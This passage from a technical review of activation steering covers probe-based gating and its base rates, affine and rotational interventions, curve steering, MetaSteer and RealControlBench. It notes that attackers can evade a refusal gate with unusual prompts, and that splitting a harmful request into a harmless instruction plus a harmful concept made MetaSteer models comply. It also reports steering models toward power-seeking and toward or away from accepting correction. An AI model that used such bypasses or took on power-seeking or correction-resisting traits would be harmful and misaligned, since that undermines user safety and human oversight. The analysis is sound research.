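Long conversations are another difficult case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probes performed poorly on inputs much longer than those in training, and proposes new designs for long inputs. It got the best accuracy with little compute by combining probes with a language model prompted to classify the input. A gate could work the same way, with a fast probe passing doubtful requests to a slower and more accurate check.

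Even a gate with few false alarms can act mostly on harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on attack datasets left out of training. They cite a probe from other work that caught 43 per cent of cases under changed conditions, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and say their own fall in the same range. The table shows what those rates would mean for 100,000 requests.

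| Share of requests that are harmful | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21,500 | 28,500 | 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 430 | 570 | 990 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 999 | 4% |

The first row resembles a typical benchmark, and the others are closer to what a public chatbot might receive. When one request in a thousand is harmful, the gate makes 23 mistaken interventions for every correct one. It is still far more selective than global steering, which would affect all 99,900 harmless requests.

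The same calculation makes CAST's results look less impressive. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, it raised refusals by 44.9 percentage points for harmful prompts and 2.2 for harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, that means about 45 more correct refusals per 100,000 requests and about 2,200 more mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A company with mostly harmless traffic would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more harmful requests.

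GAPS similarly assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally likely. In the example with averages of 2 and 0, if the spread (standard deviation) is 1 and only 1 per cent of text is toxic, the value above which text is more likely to be toxic than harmless rises from 1 to about 3.3, well above the toxic average of 2. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adjusting the assumed share of toxic text, but leave studying this to future work.

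The harm from a false alarm depends on the intervention. A mistaken refusal denies someone an answer, while a small push away from toxic language may go unnoticed. Misses are harder to judge from average rates, because the model would refuse many of the missed requests anyway. The important misses are the requests that neither the gate nor the model's own training stops, and attackers will look for these.

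An engineer also has to decide what a gate should do with inputs unlike any in its training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that weakens steering on such inputs. On one model, it kept 85 per cent of the steering strength for questions like those used to calibrate it, 7 per cent for school mathematics problems and none for MMLU. This protects general ability and suits a vector meant to improve factual answers, but it would be risky for a refusal vector, because an attacker could switch off the protection with an unusual enough prompt.

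## Multi-dimensional and nonlinear interventions

A gate changes a vector's strength and sometimes its sign, but not the line it lies along. If the direction that represents a feature changes with context, the intervention's direction has to change too. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, including using additional directions and retraining part of the model.

### Several directions and affine maps

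Adding several vectors at once doesn't by itself make steering sensitive to context. If the columns of a matrix *V* are steering vectors and the list *a* holds their strengths, steering replaces *h* with *h* + *Va*. If the strengths are fixed, *Va* is also a fixed vector, so the five-dimensional cones of refusal directions only offer a choice of vectors. A subspace is more useful if the strengths depend on the input.

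An affine map replaces the activation vector *h* with *Mh* + *b*, where *M* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed vector, so the change varies linearly with *h*. Directional ablation is a simple example, with *b* = 0.

If a feature's coding direction is *u* + *cz*, where *c* is +1 or −1 depending on the context, moving the feature from −1 to +1 requires adding 2(*u* + *cz*) to the activation vector *h*. A fixed vector can supply only the 2*u*, because the sign of 2*cz* changes with the context. An intervention that estimates *c* from *h* can supply both parts by adding 2(*u* + *c*(*h*)*z*).

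In the three-neuron code used to illustrate CCGP, picture B becomes picture A through a change of (4, 0, 2) under rule 1 and (4, 0, −2) under rule 2. The best fixed vector, (4, 0, 0), leaves the third neuron wrong by 2 under either rule. But the second neuron's activity, *h*₂, is 6 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2, so adding

(4, 0, *h*₂ − 4)

turns B into A exactly under both rules. The same trick works when the later layers cause the reversal. In the two-neuron example where adding (1, 0) raised the output by 1 when *c* was 5 and lowered it by 1 when *c* was −5, adding (*c*/5, 0) raises it by 1 in both contexts.

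An affine map can do this only if a linear readout can supply *c*. If a direction reversed when exactly one of two conditions (such as French text and role-play) held, *c* would be the exclusive-or of those conditions. The map would then fail unless the model already represented that exclusive-or along a separate direction, as Llama 2 did for some pairs of features.

### Rotation and the days of the week

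Some features need more than one dimension even within a single context. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be two separate features by this test. The days of the week are a good candidate for an irreducible feature, because GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them in order around a circle.

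If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives a point far outside the circle whose angle is still closest to Thursday's. No other fixed vector can move every day to the next one either. The seven steps lead back to Monday, so they sum to zero. Their average, which is the difference of means between "the next day" and "the current day", is therefore also zero.

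A rotation by a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, does advance every day by one:

*h* → *h* + *P*ᵀ(*R* − *I*)*P*(*h* − *m*).

Here *P* extracts the two coordinates in the plane of the circle, *R* rotates them, *I* leaves them unchanged, and *m* is the circle's centre. The change depends on the current day, and everything outside the plane stays the same.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The team then moved the model's position on the circle to another day's and set the rest of that token's activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, the answer followed the angle even at points inside and outside the circle. These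 interventions show that the circle affects the answer, although they set the day instead of advancing it.

In ordinary text, the words before a weekday complicate the rotation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The preceding words mostly shifted all seven points together, without turning the circle. Points for the same day scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, which fell to 0.23 after the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average over the seven days. Context therefore had a large effect of its own here but interacted only slightly with the day.

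These figures imply that the circle's centre typically moves by about 0.6 radii. A one-day rotation about the average centre would then miss its target by about half a radius, so a rotation can fail where the differences between days are stable. The method Gupta and colleagues used for steering avoids the problem:

*h* → *h* + μ*t* − μ*s*,

where μ*s* is the average activation vector for the current day and μ*t* the average for the target day. A shift that affects all the days equally doesn't matter. To advance the day by one, an engineer would need seven fixed vectors and a test for which day the text mentions.

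For weekdays, a smooth path has no clear advantage over these seven vectors. When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B evenly round the circle at layer 2, its output changed in steps, with little change near each day. Moving a weekday up to halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's predicted time for events such as a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. Moves of the same size along a direction that separates "early" from "late" changed the prediction by one to two hours. But days are discrete, so a trait that comes in degrees might behave differently.

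### Following a curve

A curve can represent a trait that comes in degrees. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns image generators, gives a general formula. An encoder *e* estimates the current position on the curve, and a function γ converts a position into an activation vector. To move by α, the method changes *h* to

*h* + γ(*e*(*h*) + α) − γ(*e*(*h*)).

If the curve is straight, the formula always adds the same vector for a given α. If γ(*x*) = (*x*, *x*²), moving from 0 to 1 adds (1, 1), but moving from 2 to 3 adds (1, 5). A single curve can therefore account for a direction that changes with the amount of the trait already present, but not one that changes with the language or the model's role, unless *e* and γ also represent those.

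*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along a fitted curve keeps outputs close to natural ones, while steering in a straight line passes through unnatural regions. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that outputs changed smoothly only when they steered close to the model's output.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a curved method with a difference of means. The curved method uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis to convert an activation vector into a small set of coordinates that include products of the original ones. It moves a fixed distance in those coordinates, converts the result back, and restores whatever the coordinates left out. The table shows the paper's largest reported effects for two small models. The first four rows give the percentage-point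 rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer, and the others give the rise in a judge's score out of 100 for free text.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, fixed vector | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
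| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On free text, which is closer to how people use a model, it won only three of eight and tied one. The fixed vector's tiny effects on Phi's choices may also be due to the strength at which it was applied. Both methods use a direction of length 1, but in different spaces, so the same α can produce a much larger change with one than with the other. The scores measure only the trait, not how much either method reduced fluency or accuracy.

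Raval and colleagues attribute their gains to the shape of the activations. They grouped the examples without the trait into clusters, built a vector for each cluster, and found that these vectors pointed in different directions. This is weaker evidence that the trait's direction changes than it seems, because the vectors can differ even if the trait adds the same vector everywhere. If a cluster contains examples that happen to lie far to one side, their differences from the paired examples with the trait will tend to point back the other way.

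The method also needs far more data than a difference of means does. The researchers generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait. They acknowledge that the conversions may slow text generation.

### MetaSteer

The most flexible option is to learn how the change should depend on the activation. *IDEEA* (2026) uses a fairly simple form of this. It stores several directions and, in one version, chooses the one whose cluster is nearest the current activation vector. MetaSteer, by Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), instead alters the attention mechanism in every layer.

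Attention uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on each other token, the value matrix determines what information it takes, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. MetaSteer replaces each matrix *W* with

*W* + *AB*ᵀ,

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices with 16 columns each. This is a standard form of inexpensive fine-tuning, known as low-rank adaptation. The added weights stay fixed after training, but their effect doesn't. If *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the activation vectors of two tokens, written as rows, the new query and key weights change the attention score between them by

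*xᵢ Q xⱼ*ᵀ / √*d*,

where *Q* is a fixed matrix and *d* the number of dimensions. (The full version also takes the distance between the tokens into account.) The change multiplies the two vectors together, so what one token contributes depends on the other. A fixed steering vector contains no such product.

The user states the desired concept in words, in a separate field of the prompt, and the adapted model answers accordingly. To train the adapters, Jafari and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same instruction, one that expressed the concept and one that didn't. Training made the first more probable relative to the second. They trained the Llama and Qwen models on 164,845 pairs and the Gemma models on 61,857, then tested each model on three benchmarks without further training.

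AxBench tests whether a model can work a concept, often an irrelevant one, into its answer. It scores how well the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, each from 0 to 2. CLaS-Bench tests whether the model answers in a chosen language and stays relevant, with a maximum score of 100. The next table compares MetaSteer's combined scores with those of prompting on AxBench and of the best previously reported method on CLaS-Bench.

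| Model | AxBench, prompting | AxBench, MetaSteer | CLaS-Bench, best earlier method | CLaS-Bench, MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

On the third benchmark, which concerns personality traits, the two sides were within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale.

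These are good results, but they don't show that nonlinearity produced the gains. MetaSteer combines prompting with fine-tuning, while the competing method on AxBench was prompting alone. The training pairs also came from the AxBench project, so the adapted models had already been trained on that kind of task. A fairer test would train a fixed vector for each concept on the same pairs. Jafari and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the average direction of MetaSteer's effect with a difference of means. The two agreed best for broad changes such as the output language and worst for concepts such as how an argument develops, but cosine similarity doesn't measure which would have steered better.

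Alongside these gains, the AxBench score for following the instruction fell in five of the six models, most of all in Gemma 2 2B, from 1.77 to 1.47. Accuracy on MMLU changed by about half a percentage point at most, but that test used ordinary exam questions, so it measured the effect of having the adapters in place, not the effect of steering towards a concept.

The evidence on decisions is weaker. The team steered models towards emotions such as anger in games about dividing money, and checked whether their choices shifted in the same direction as people's. Each of 15 results scored two points if the shifts agreed and one if the model's shift was unclear, for a maximum of 30. MetaSteer beat the reference method in five of six models, with scores from 15 to 22. Random shifts would average 15. MetaSteer also beat the reference method in five of six models in branching social scenarios, typically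 by four to six points out of 100.

MetaSteer also created a safety problem. When the researchers split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a harmful concept, the adapted models sometimes complied. Because the method makes a model better at expressing any concept it receives, it also helps people who supply dangerous ones.

### When a vector can match a prompt

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, set out conditions under which a vector should do as well as a prompt. If *f*(*h*) measures the desired behaviour, the gradient's estimate of a vector's effect, α*v* · ∇*f*(*h*), is wrong by at most

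½*K*α²|*v*|²,

where *K* is the largest curvature of *f* in the region. Doubling the strength doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the possible error. Suppose *v* has length 1, the predicted effect is 3 per unit of strength, and *K* is 2. At α = 1 the effect is 3, give or take 1. At α = 4 it is 12, give or take 16, so the formula no longer guarantees even its sign.

A prompt also shifts the activation vector. Suppose its entire effect is a shift of length *B* at the steered layer, and that this shift does not change the answer's quality to first order. Then the best vector of length *B* that meets the same quality condition does as well as the prompt, to within *KB*². This result applies to one context at a time. The best vector may differ between two contexts, and Cai and colleagues do not bound the loss from using a single vector in both.

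A prompt can also do something that a vector added at one token can't. Its words stay in the conversation, and every later layer can draw on them through attention. Let *D* be the total amount by which this raises the score. If the prompt's own shift already points in the best direction, no allowed vector of length up to *B* can beat the prompt when

*D* ≥ *K*²*B*³ / 2*H*,

where *H* is the slope of *f* in that direction. With *K* = 1, *B* = 1 and *H* = 2, the prompt needs an advantage of only 0.25 from the later layers. Cai and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism, not a tested explanation of their results. It covers a vector added once, whereas their experiments also involve steering throughout an answer.

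The benchmark compares prompting with up to six methods of steering along fixed directions, including the difference of means. For each test, the table gives the success rate of prompting and of the best steering method.

| Test | Qwen3 8B, prompt | Qwen3 8B, steering | Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, steering | Gemma 2 9B, prompt | Gemma 2 9B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a rule about form | 95.6 | 39.3 | 90.9 | 28.0 | 89.9 | 34.0 |
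| Using a tool correctly after a follow-up | 24.5 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 45.3 | 26.5 |
| Using tools over a whole conversation | 9.5 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Solving mathematical problems | 79.3 | 84.3 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 46.9 | 48.3 | 51.1 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.1 |

Steering's wins are small, and choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results favours it. In Gemma, the results on whole conversations were 7 successes against 6 out of 600. Always giving the more common of the two safety labels would score at least 50 per cent, so neither approach did well on safety.

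The limits of a constant push are clearest in the rules about form. No steering method got a model to end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", although prompts did. That rule requires the model to behave differently at the end of its answer than in the middle, which is a form of context dependence within a single reply. Steering worked better for writing in lower case, a rule that applies to every word alike.

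Side effects also differed. In Llama, the difference-of-means vector shortened mathematical reasoning by 19.3 per cent, but accuracy fell from 50.6 to 30.6 per cent. A prompt shortened the reasoning by 29.6 per cent and left accuracy at 47.2 per cent.

The benchmark includes neither nonlinear methods nor fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a more flexible intervention would close the gap. Raval and colleagues used the same kind of data for both their methods, but their main results don't include prompting, a fine-tuned model, or a measure of side effects. MetaSteer's tests include prompting and side effects but don't match the training data across methods. The closest comparison with fine-tuning remains Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study of personal values, in which steering alone did slightly worse than either fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt.

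### The case for a fixed vector

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a fixed vector requires estimating 4,096 numbers, and a full affine map requires about 16.8 million. With 500 training examples, the full map can reproduce any set of changes exactly, including accidental ones, because it has 4,097 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate. By contrast, most of Braun's vectors were stable after about 150 pairs. A restricted map such as 2(*u* + *c*(*h*)*z*) needs far fewer examples than the full map, but someone has to label the contexts, and the map may fail in any unlabeled context.

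A fixed vector is also easier to inspect than a nonlinear intervention. An engineer can compare it with other directions and, if its effect differs between two contexts, needs to investigate only the later layers. A nonlinear intervention may itself make a different change in each context.

A vector can fail for reasons other than the feature's geometry. Too much strength can reverse an effect that was correct at a lower strength, so the engineer should first try the vector at half strength or less. Another common problem is a noisy estimate, in which case two vectors built from separate halves of the examples will disagree. The case for a context-dependent intervention becomes strong if each of two contexts has a vector that works reliably there but fails or reverses in the other context at every reasonable strength. Even then, two vectors and a gate that selects between them may be enough,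 if the gate can detect the context.
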